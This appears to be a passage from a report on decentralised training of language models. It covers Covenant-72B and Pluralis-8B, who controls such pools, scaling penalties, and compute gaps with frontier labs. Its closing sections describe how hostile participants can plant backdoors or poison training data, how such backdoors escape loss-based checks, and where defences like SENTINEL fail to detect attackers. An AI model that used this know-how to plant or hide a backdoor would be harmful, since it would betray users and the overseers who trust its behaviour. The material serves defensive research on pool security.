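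1. Every participant trained its copy for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, on text that it had downloaded in advance.
2. It compressed its pseudo-gradient with SparseLoCo and uploaded the result to its own storage space at Cloudflare, an American internet company.
3. A validator running Gauntlet, Covenant AI's scoring software, rated the participants' updates and selected at most 20.
4. All participants downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and began the next round from the same weights.

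At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round, and the validator used 16.9 of those updates. The surplus was partly deliberate, so that another participant could immediately replace one that dropped out. The validator also rejected updates that looked poor or copied.

Lidin and colleagues measured an average of 70 seconds between one 20-minute training phase and the next, so the chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. They give bandwidth limits of 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads, but at 110 Mbps, uploading a compressed update for a model of this size (about 16 gigabits) would take almost two and a half minutes. The measured time is therefore a better guide than the stated limits. At the measured pace, the run's 6,190 rounds would take about three months.

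The organisers kept adjusting the run during training. Fewer participants joined than the original schedule required, so the organisers extended it. When progress stalled late in the run, they made smaller updates to the shared weights after each round. They ended by training on 14 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, computer code and mathematics.

Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two models from conventional data centres, K2 from the open research project LLM360 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

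| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
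| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 and somewhat worse than LLaMA-2-70B, which had nearly twice as much training text. That is a respectable result for a pool with changing members. Its lead on MMLU may come from the selected material used in the final phase and not from the way the pool trained, because before that phase it scored 62.5, below both of the others. As with INTELLECT-1, differences in training text also make the comparison less reliable.

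LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so matching it did not put the pool near the frontier. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, says people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it seems old-fashioned in 2026. Covenant AI later fine-tuned Covenant-72B into a chatbot without using the pool. The chatbot followed instructions much better than K2's chat version (64.7 against 45.5 per cent on one test) but did worse on simple mathematical word problems (63.9 against 79.0).

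### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis required much less of its contributors. To help train Pluralis-8B, a contributor needed only a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, along with 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a download speed of 200 Mbps and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Avraham and colleagues could use such small cards because each node held the layers of only one of the model's seven stages. Pluralis trained the model between 14 May and 23 June 2026 and described it in a report in July. It excluded almost all data-centre chips to show that the system could work without them.

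The model has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Contributors supplied 330 nodes, run by 176 operators. Nodes constantly joined and left, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures, including repeats by the same node. Pluralis admitted about 60 nodes at a time. It received requests to join from 612 different internet addresses and accepted 208, typically after a wait of several hours.

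New contributors didn't influence the model straight away. A new node's copy of the weights was out of date, and averaging it with the others would have undone some of their progress. So for its first 400 steps, the node only received the others' averages. For the next 100, it processed text but still didn't affect the shared weights. At about 50 seconds per step, this took about seven hours.

The pool processed around 170,000 tokens per second. Adjusted for the combined peak speed of its chips, this was 63 per cent of what a cluster of H100s achieves when training a Meta model of similar size. Much of the lost capacity was in the five middle stages, where the contributors were. Processors there were busy 42 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent in the first and last stages. Pluralis had put more machines than necessary in the middle so that departures wouldn't slow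 down the whole pipeline. Contributors with the longest network delays completed about 40 per cent fewer batches than those with the shortest, although they also tended to have slower cards. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference.

Training held up well despite the turnover. When many contributors left at once about two-thirds of the way through, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. The loss nearly matched the data-centre reference, but the reference covers only the first 27,000 of the run's 60,000 steps. The reference also used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not whether compression made the results worse.

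Judging by their hardware, many contributors probably rented servers or ran small server businesses rather than using home computers. Half of the nodes had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming PC has, and 22 per cent used the L40S, the only data-centre card Pluralis allowed.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. It trained alone for the first 5,000 steps. After that, it ran all the nodes in the first and last stages (8 and 16 respectively) and four in each middle stage. In the period for which Avraham and colleagues give a breakdown, the first and last stages made up 30 per cent of the pool's peak speed. If Pluralis used the same type of chip in the middle stages, it supplied more than half of the total.

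### Who could stop or change the run

Both projects call themselves permissionless, and both spread their hardware among many owners. Looking for control points helps show how much control those owners had. Control points are people, companies or services that the pool cannot run without, and that an authority could therefore address.

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
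| Choice of training text | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Admission | Registration on Bittensor's Subnet 3, without approval | The Authorizer, a single service that Pluralis runs |
| Judging the work | A validator with Covenant AI's software | Technical checks on entry and during training |
| Storing and combining updates | Cloudflare stores them; each participant averages them | Pluralis' nodes average them |
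| Payment | TAO, through the Bittensor blockchain | None comparable; a public score |
| Access to the full weights | Every participant | Pluralis |
| Release | Covenant AI, under an open licence | Pluralis |

Pluralis-8B was the more centralised of the two, even though it was open to people with much smaller machines. The Authorizer inspected each applicant's hardware and software, assigned it to a stage and issued a digital pass. The pass let nodes recognise one another without contacting the Authorizer again, but it soon expired, so Pluralis could expel anyone by refusing to renew it. Pluralis could also change the entry requirements during the run, and it controlled the programs that fed text into the pipeline and carried results from one stage to the next. Switching off its 24 nodes in the first and last stages would have stopped training at once.

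Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and describe a protocol without central coordination as a goal. Their statement that no single party ever possesses the full weights was true of the contributors, who could join only the middle stages, but it is harder to reconcile with Pluralis's role. Pluralis had nodes in all seven stages and saved copies of their weights, so it could assemble the whole model.

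The company has since removed one of its control points. In Pluralis-13B, a test run from September 2026 that covered 62.4 billion tokens, nodes passed their results directly to each other instead of sending them through central programs.

In Covenant-72B, by contrast, every participant kept the complete model on its own server throughout training. Covenant AI could decide when to publish an official version, but it could hardly have kept the weights secret from 70 participants. Its influence came from running the process. Participants followed its training recipe, used its prepared text and waited in each round for the validator's list. If Cloudflare had closed their accounts, they couldn't have exchanged updates until they moved to another provider.

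That last step would probably not have been difficult, because many companies sell similar storage. A control point is less useful to an authority if the pool can replace it within days. The people who understand the training code and can repair a failing run are much harder to replace than a storage account.

The usual statistics on decentralisation cover little of what determines who controls a pool. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) applies measures from research on Bitcoin to Bittensor's subnets, such as how unequally participants share the tokens and how few wallets could together hold a majority. Those figures matter for control of the ledger, but a subnet with thousands of equally rich token holders could still depend on one company's code.

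### Who settles disputes

In the public programmes, an authority makes decisions under published rules. In a run like Pluralis-8B, the organiser can settle a dispute by withdrawing a participant's pass. Bittensor is supposed to have no such authority, and a dispute tested this a month after Covenant-72B was presented.

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the Bittensor network. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people jointly held the keys needed to approve network upgrades, and Dare alleged that the co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own discussion channels, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens to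 put pressure on the company. The price of TAO fell by 15 per cent within two hours.

Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend payments. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports his explanation that he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that this affected their payments as anyone else's sale would. He put the sales at less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the network's upgrades.

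These statements don't establish who was right about the motives. But even if Steeves's account is correct, a large investor could reduce a subnet's income by selling tokens, and a co-founder could overrule its owner in the subnet's own channel. Neither man referred the matter to an independent body. Dare responded by leaving, and Steeves announced that Bittensor would introduce a new system of subnet ownership based on how long owners commit their tokens.

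Within four days of Covenant AI's departure, Steeves had rebuilt Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic, according to *Teutonic Is Live*, an article on TAO Daily, a site that supports Bittensor. The new subnet no longer pools machines to train a model. Each miner takes the best model so far, trains it alone with any data, method and hardware, and submits the result as a challenger. An evaluator tests both models on the same passages, and the challenger replaces the current best model only if it predicts the text better by a set margin. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that challengers won 203 of 2,163 such tests between June and August 2026.

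The winners' improvements accumulate in one model, but the computing power used for more than 90 per cent of the challenges adds nothing to it. The contest still produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters that scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU, well above the score of Covenant-72B, a model more than eight times as large. However, miners chose their own training text, and Dendrite Holdings documents no check on whether it included the test questions.

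This design doesn't need common training code or an exchange of updates every 20 minutes, so it has fewer control points than Covenant-72B had. The organisers still choose the mixture of texts on which the evaluator compares models, so they decide what counts as an improvement. Their technical report lists Jacob Steeves as first author.

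## How close can pooled training come to the largest models?

To match the leading companies, a pool would need training methods that work well with many more nodes, and it would need enough hardware. The methods have scaled fairly well, though mostly in small experiments. Hardware is the bigger obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B.

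### What extra nodes cost

DiLoCo tends to produce worse models as the number of nodes grows. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this effect by training models of nine sizes, both with DiLoCo and with exchange at every step. They used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computing power, and 30 local steps between exchanges. They worked on Google's own chips, so a "node" here is a group of chips that trains one copy. The table shows how DiLoCo's final loss compared with that of exchange at every step:

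| Parameters | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

With a single node, there are no updates to exchange, but DiLoCo still applies its momentum every 30 steps, and this alone improved the model slightly. With eight nodes, the penalty shrank steadily as models grew, but with four it stopped shrinking at 2.4 billion parameters. That may be because Charles and colleagues searched for the best settings only up to that size and predicted them for the two largest models.

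These percentages look tiny, but loss falls so slowly as models grow that making up even 1 per cent takes a lot of computing power. Charles and colleagues summarise their results in a formula:

L ≈ 19.2 × M^0.0116 ÷ N^0.0985

Here L is the loss, M the number of nodes and N the number of parameters. Going from one node to eight raises the loss by 2.4 per cent. A pool could offset this increase by training a model with 28 per cent more parameters on 28 per cent more text, which takes about 1.6 times as many FLOP (1.28²). Epoch AI estimates a factor of 1.5 from the individual results.

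Epoch AI extrapolates from this to a pool of 10,000 nodes, which it estimates would need about six times as many FLOP as a data centre to produce an equally good model. This figure follows if each further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the FLOP needed by 1.5, since 10,000 is about 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. With the formula's 1.6 instead of 1.5, the penalty is almost ninefold.

Charles and colleagues also tested at most 8 nodes, far fewer than 10,000, and later experiments suggest that the penalty can grow faster than the formula predicts. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports tests with up to 128 nodes on a model with 178 million parameters. At 128 nodes, the best method, which replaces DiLoCo's plain averaging with a technique for merging models, ended with a loss 9.7 per cent above that of ordinary training, compared with the formula's prediction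 of about 6 per cent. Converted into computing power in the same way as before, 9.7 per cent is a factor of more than six, so this small model already had the penalty at 128 nodes that Epoch AI expected at 10,000. In *LACCO* (2026), DiLoCo's loss on a 134-million-parameter model rose by 6.9 per cent between 2 and 16 nodes, where the formula predicts 2.4 per cent. However, the researchers kept most settings fixed as they added nodes, which probably made the result worse than necessary.

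Models of this size are far too small to settle the question, because larger models were less affected in the tests by Charles and colleagues. Nobody has published a comparable test with both a large model and hundreds of copies, so the sixfold figure is best treated as a rough guess that could be too high or too low.

Some of the penalty may be avoidable. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces it partly to how AdamW works on each node. If more nodes share a fixed-size batch, each processes less text per step, and AdamW's statistics about the weights become less reliable. AdamW uses those statistics to rescale the node's changes before the node sends anything, and averaging can't fully undo the resulting errors. Settings designed for small batches might therefore help.

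The evidence on long gaps between exchanges is also mixed. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerated them better, at least up to 300 local steps. By contrast, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that going from 100 to 1,000 steps hardly affected a model with 160 million parameters but clearly hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Both findings could be right, since they cover different ranges. If so, a pool with very slow connections can't simply keep lengthening the gaps as its models grow.

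The penalty depends on the number of copies of the model, not the number of chips. Covenant-72B had few copies because each participant brought a powerful server. Splitting the layers of each copy among many machines also keeps the number of copies low, and it allowed Pluralis to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards.

### Larger models over ordinary connections

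Bandwidth is less of a barrier when machines exchange updates less often. Charles and colleagues simulated the training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Keeping the processors busy half the time required a connection of 324 gigabits per second when the machines exchanged updates at every step, but only 1.7 gigabits per second when they did so after every 300 local steps, even without compression.

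Epoch AI estimates how much further INTELLECT-1 could have scaled with the same connections. Sending 4 bits per value instead of 8 would halve the traffic, and sending only a quarter of the values would cut it by another factor of four. Together, these changes would allow a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so the run could have used 64 times as much computing power, or nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Exchanging data while computation continues would multiply that by four, to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI warns that developers haven't tested many of these techniques at scale or in combination, and that some will probably fail.

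In real runs so far, pooled training seems to cause only a modest loss of quality. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about as well on Epoch's index of AI capabilities as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained conventionally around the same time with a similar amount of computing power.

*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit-per-second network, 357 times faster than the method it uses for comparison. That speedup only makes sense relative to ordinary training over an equally slow network, since no software can make such a link outperform a data centre's cabling. The experiment supports the view that bandwidth needn't stop a pool from training a model of this size. It isn't evidence that independent owners can organise such a run, because a slow link affects training in the same way whoever owns the machines. Having more parameters than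 Covenant-72B also doesn't make it a bigger run, because the number of FLOP depends just as much on the amount of training text.

### The gap in computing power

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that pooled training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. The biggest pooled projects had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI describes them as about 1,000 times smaller than the frontier, which fits the top of that range. Grok 4 used more than 8,000 times as much training compute as INTELLECT-1, which was at the bottom.

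If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold every year. A thousandfold gap would then take five years to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half, which points to 2031. Its forecast that pools won't catch up this decade therefore holds even if they keep growing this fast, but only by a year or so.

The pools described above did not sustain the 20-fold annual growth in 2026. At that rate, the record for pooled training should reach about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI had already given for 2025, and Pluralis-8B took only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. One large run could still restore the trend, because a handful of projects determine it.

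Large companies have meanwhile kept building data centres. When Epoch AI made its forecast, the biggest had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. By late 2026, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.1 million. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that site could perform almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about 8,000 times as many as it took to train Covenant-72B. That figure is an estimate of the site's capacity rather than the size of a known run, and companies use much of their capacity for other work. Still, the gap has probably widened since Epoch AI measured it.

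The pools may also have started further behind than Epoch AI's figures suggest. Epoch AI estimated the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But if training Covenant-72B took about three months, as its measured pace implies, its total computation averages only 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about 5,000 times slower than the data centre. The validator left out some participants' updates, but that explains only a small part of the discrepancy.

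### Where a pool could find more hardware

There are enough chips in the world for a much larger pool. Repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, or about 870,000 with the sixfold penalty for having many nodes. The larger figure is only about 4 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but around 15 per cent of the chips held by anyone other than the five biggest owners. Epoch AI thinks a significant share of the world's chips could be idle for long periods but doubts that pools could obtain more than a fraction. It looks at two older networks to judge how large that fraction might be.

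At its peak, the volunteer network **Folding@home** performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which would add up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI notes that this is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and other models of its generation. That total would require every processor to work at its peak rate throughout. At 40 per cent of that rate, the total falls to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the sixfold penalty, the resulting model would be no better than one trained in a data centre with 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times the compute used for Covenant-72B. Even this estimate is generous, because most of Folding@home's machines had ordinary processors and could not hold a large model.

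Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will buy if a network pays them. Its miners, who compete to solve mathematical puzzles in return for new coins, own equipment worth about $30 billion. Epoch AI calculates that the same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well above the largest runs of 2025. If the same chips were spread among 10,000 nodes, the sixfold penalty would reduce this to the equivalent of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

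Bitcoin miners' machines can't train AI models, so a pool would have to persuade people to buy new hardware on this scale. Miners invest because they can sell the coins they earn. A training pool would need a reward that investors trusted just as much. TAO's price fell suddenly when Covenant AI left Bittensor, which suggests that investors don't yet trust TAO that much.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that pools could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough to sustain their earlier pace for three to six years. The range is wide because the amount of growth depends mostly on whether contributors will be volunteers or investors.

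Pools could also catch up if the largest runs stopped growing. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with current technology, three-month runs become inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 40 times the size of Grok 4's run, because chips spend too much time moving data. The limit could be more than 100 times higher if larger models can learn from much larger batches. This limit is unlikely to help pools much, since it affects only very large runs and pools' slow connections make moving data even harder.

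### One company with many sites

A large company can spread a run over many places without most of these difficulties. Epoch AI studied a hypothetical run that needs 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. It chose 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Each plant would have a data centre next to it, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable would connect the data centres.

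Together the sites would have about 3.7 million graphics processors and could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times as much as Grok 4 took. The design uses no low-communication methods at all, and the data centres exchange updates after every step:

- **Number of steps:** 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million
- **Time per step:** 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds
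- **Time for signals to travel around the ring:** 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds
- **Total time per exchange, at 6 petabits per second:** about 220 milliseconds

The exchanges would therefore lengthen the run by less than 5 per cent even if the processors stopped to wait for them. Six petabits per second is as much as 100 million home connections can upload together, but the cable and switches would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and another $150 billion for the servers inside them.

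Epoch AI still expects companies to build the largest single sites they can before they resort to such a network. More links mean more things that can fail, and the cables would need permits from many authorities. A single site also leaves a company free to adopt future training methods that need more communication.

Companies have begun to use parts of this approach. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 per cent of the speed it achieved with a similar number of processors in one place. Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks that join separate buildings, campuses or regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

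Google DeepMind is also adapting low-communication training to its own data centres. Its main concern is hardware failure. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run with 1.2 million chips suffers a failure every 26 seconds, and in conventional training each failure interrupts all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which they can carry on:

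1. Groups of chips called learners each train their own copy of the model at their own pace.
2. At every step, a central synchroniser collects one of the model's 24 fragments from the learners that are ready. It needs only one learner to proceed, but waits briefly for others if there is time.
3. It combines the fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text.
4. It sends the result to the learners, which insert it into their copies without having stopped work.

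The brief wait matters when machines differ in speed. In a test with two generations of Google's chips, when the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, they worked only 84 per cent of the time and the model's average score on text tests was 54.4. When it never waited, the learners were always busy but the score fell to 51.4. With the brief wait, they were always busy and the score was 55.3.

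In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and eight learners, the system did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that can continue with fewer chips after a failure. The researchers also reproduced such failures while training a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. It scored 69.8 on the text tests, and a model trained with the conventional system scored 69.7. They used only about a thousand physical chips, and that training took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's total. The results are therefore better evidence about reliability than about the quality of frontier-sized models.

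Google has also tested the system over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the training used connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet links between data centres can provide, and was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. A company that used this approach would not need to lay the expensive cables in Epoch AI's design, so it could more easily combine sites that were not built to be used together.

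### Who gains most

Companies with several large data centres have the most to gain. They already own or rent the chips, and they need only a few copies of the model, so its quality suffers little or not at all. They can also use spare capacity. In one of Google's tests, a run that started with four learners and added up to twelve more whenever they were available finished in 62 per cent of the original time. With the same extra chips, a run that used exchange at every step took 80 per cent of the original time.

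Small contributors gain a share in a model that none of them could have trained alone. Epoch AI expects pools to produce larger open models that trail the frontier, and thinks better algorithms and chips will keep them from falling too far behind in capability.

Between these extremes, a consortium of medium-sized data centres could get much closer to the frontier than a crowd with the same hardware. If eight partners each contributed 10,000 H100s for 100 days, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With Epoch AI's penalty of 1.5 for eight nodes, their model would match one trained in a single data centre with about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a third of the estimate for Grok 4. If 10,000 participants contributed eight H100s each, the sixfold penalty would reduce this to less than a tenth of the Grok 4 estimate. An authority could also find the consortium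 much more easily, since each partner would need a site with 10,000 advanced chips.

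## How can a pool protect a model from its own members?

Anyone who runs a pool open to strangers has to expect some of them to cheat. A participant might collect rewards for work they never did, send updates that damage the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it, copy the weights, or read private training data. An honest participant's computer can also do harm if an intruder controls it. No single defence covers all these threats, so pools combine several and rely on trust in the organiser for whatever those don't cover.

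### Paying only for useful work

Covenant-72B's organisers paid participants, which gave people a reason to fake the work. Gauntlet, the scoring software that selected the updates, judges each update by what it does to the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe the original version, which they used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A validator running Gauntlet does the following in each round:

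1. **Quick checks.** It checks that updates arrived on time and in the right format. Participants also send a few of their weights, which reveal whether their copy of the model is up to date. Each failure cuts a participant's score by a quarter, so five in a row leave less than a quarter of it.
2. **Loss before and after.** It picks a few participants at random (five per round for the 1.2-billion-parameter model). For each one, it measures the model's loss on some text, applies the participant's update to a copy of the model, and measures the loss again.
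3. **Assigned and unassigned data.** Every participant must train on a particular portion of the text. The validator compares how much the update helps on that portion with how much it helps on randomly chosen text.
4. **Ranking over time.** The validator ranks the participants it has just tested and adjusts their long-term ratings, much as a chess federation does after a tournament.
5. **Selection.** It multiplies each rating by the participant's record in the third step. The participants with the highest results enter the average.

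The second step uses this formula:

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here L is the loss, θ the current weights, Δ the participant's pseudo-gradient and β a small step size. A positive score means the update improved the model. The scores fluctuate from round to round even when a participant changes nothing, so the validator keeps only the ranking.

The third step is meant to catch copying. Suppose the loss is 2.500 on both kinds of text, and an honest participant's update lowers it to 2.480 on the assigned text and 2.490 on the random text. The update helped more on the text the participant was supposed to train on, so the validator records +1. A copied update would lower the loss about equally on the copier's assigned text and the random text, so the validator would record +1 about as often as −1. The copier's running average and final score would both stay near zero. The same check catches someone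 who registers twice and submits one update under both names.

Rewards rise with the square of the difference between a participant's score and the lowest score in the pool. Someone with ten processors therefore earns more by running one strong participant than ten weak ones.

The 1.2-billion-parameter model came within half a percentage point of a conventionally trained model on three standard tests, although its participants may have processed more text. In simulations, a participant who trained on twice as much text as the others earned a higher rating, and one whose model was three rounds out of date earned a lower one. None of the simulated participants deliberately tried to sabotage the model, so the simulations are better evidence that Gauntlet can identify diligent participants than that it can stop attacks.

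Gauntlet deliberately doesn't check how a participant produced its update, because participants may find better settings or use extra data. The validator therefore can't know what else went into the update. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour may still not show up in the scores, and that a single extreme update may get into the average before its sender's rating falls.

### Limiting one extreme update

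The original Gauntlet dealt with extreme updates by giving all of them the same length, meaning the overall size of the changes they contain. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues scaled updates relative to the median length instead. A simple case with only one weight shows why this helps. Five participants propose changing it by +0.9, +1.0, +1.0, +1.1 and −100:

- **Plain average:** (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 − 100) ÷ 5 = −19.2
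- **Median size of the five changes:** 1.0
- **Average after scaling each change to the median size:** (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 5 = +0.6

The four honest participants alone would have moved the weight by +1.0. After scaling, the fifth participant can slow them down but can't reverse their work. The mean size would be a poor yardstick because the extreme update inflates it, here to 20.8.

Scaling limits the size of a participant's update but not its direction, so a harmful update of ordinary size passes through unchanged. If three of the five participants were hostile and each sent −1, the average would be −0.2 and the model would get worse.

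### Robust averaging

Researchers call faulty or hostile participants "Byzantine" and have long studied ways of averaging that tolerate them. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) names three well-known methods. Krum selects the update that lies closest to its neighbours, so in the example with five participants it would choose one of the changes of +1.0 and ignore the −100. Bulyan repeats a similar selection several times, then discards the most extreme values for each weight and averages the rest. CenteredClip starts from a reference point and limits how far any one update can pull the result away from it.

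All three assume that most participants are honest and that honest updates look alike, so an honest participant who trains on text in a rare language may look like an attacker. Pools avoid much of this problem by giving participants random portions of a common dataset. Lidin and colleagues note that many of the more sophisticated methods slow training or add a lot of extra work.

Compression also makes robust averaging harder. Covenant-72B's participants each sent only 1.56 per cent of the values in an update. If the pool had taken the median of 20 participants' values for each weight, the result would nearly always have been zero, because most participants would usually have sent nothing for that weight. A pool that combines strong compression with robust averaging needs a method designed for both.

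### Why a good average can hide a bad behaviour

A hidden behaviour, or backdoor, appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every million passages and the backdoor raises the loss on those passages by 5, a very large increase. The average loss over all text rises by only 0.000005. A validator's test of an update on 1,000 passages has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including the trigger. The update may well improve the model on everything else, and so earn a good score.

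In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single participant could plant a backdoor in a model whose layers are split across a pool. They divided a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages, put a hostile participant in charge of one middle stage, and fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. The participant could see neither the model's input text nor its answers.

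The researchers then gave the model harmful requests. It responded safely about 80 per cent of the time without the trigger and 6 per cent of the time with it. The loss on ordinary finance conversations was almost the same as in an honest run. Further safety training didn't remove the backdoor, which still worked in 60 per cent of cases.

The hostile participant had the advantage of knowing the starting model and which layers it controlled, which is easier when a pool fine-tunes a public model than when it trains a new one from scratch. The pool also had no defence during training. Gauntlet works in a different kind of pool, where each participant trains a whole copy of the model and the others' updates dilute any one participant's influence, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would have been to corrupt Covenant-72B. It does show that a healthy loss curve is weak evidence that a model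 hasn't been corrupted.

Several attackers can also do more damage together than separate checks on each would suggest. After pre-training, developers often fine-tune a model on example answers and then train it on people's preferences between answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies separate attackers who poison the data for these two stages. When the model learned directly from the preferences, a fixed amount of poisoned data did more damage if the attackers divided it between the stages. When a second model learned the preferences and scored the first model's answers, the attacks worked only in combination. If a pool hands its model to someone else for fine-tuning, the model may therefore be unsafe even when separate checks on each party find no problem.

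### Corrupted signals between stages

SENTINEL is Pluralis's defence for pools that split a model's layers among participants. In these pools, no averaging dilutes a corrupted result before it reaches the next stage. Trusted computers called verifiers sit between the stages and keep a running average of the signals that pass through. If a participant's signal differs too much from that average on any of four measures, the verifier records a violation. Five violations lead to a ban, as does a single very large deviation, but a long stretch of normal behaviour gradually clears earlier violations.

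Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL on a 600-million-parameter model with 128 participants, a quarter of them hostile. A run with no attack reached a loss of 3.82. Without SENTINEL, the worst attack left the model with a loss of 11.76, about what an untrained model would get. With SENTINEL, the loss stayed between 3.81 and 3.84 for all 12 ways of corrupting the forward pass.

It did less well on the corrections that travel backwards through the model. Four of 12 attacks escaped detection altogether and left the loss between 3.89 and 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too subtle to detect do limited damage, and these results mostly fit that claim.

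Larger models were harder to protect. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 participants, SENTINEL found only 69 per cent of the attackers, although the final loss was close to normal (3.71, compared with 3.67). In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, most of the participants it flagged were honest.

SENTINEL also depends on honest verifiers, honest first and last stages, an honest majority in every other stage, and a warm-up period without attackers, which took up 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main tests. All the attacks tested were meant to disrupt training. A backdoor like the one Ersoy and colleagues planted, which hardly affects ordinary performance, would be a different and probably harder test.

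### Checking how participants did the work

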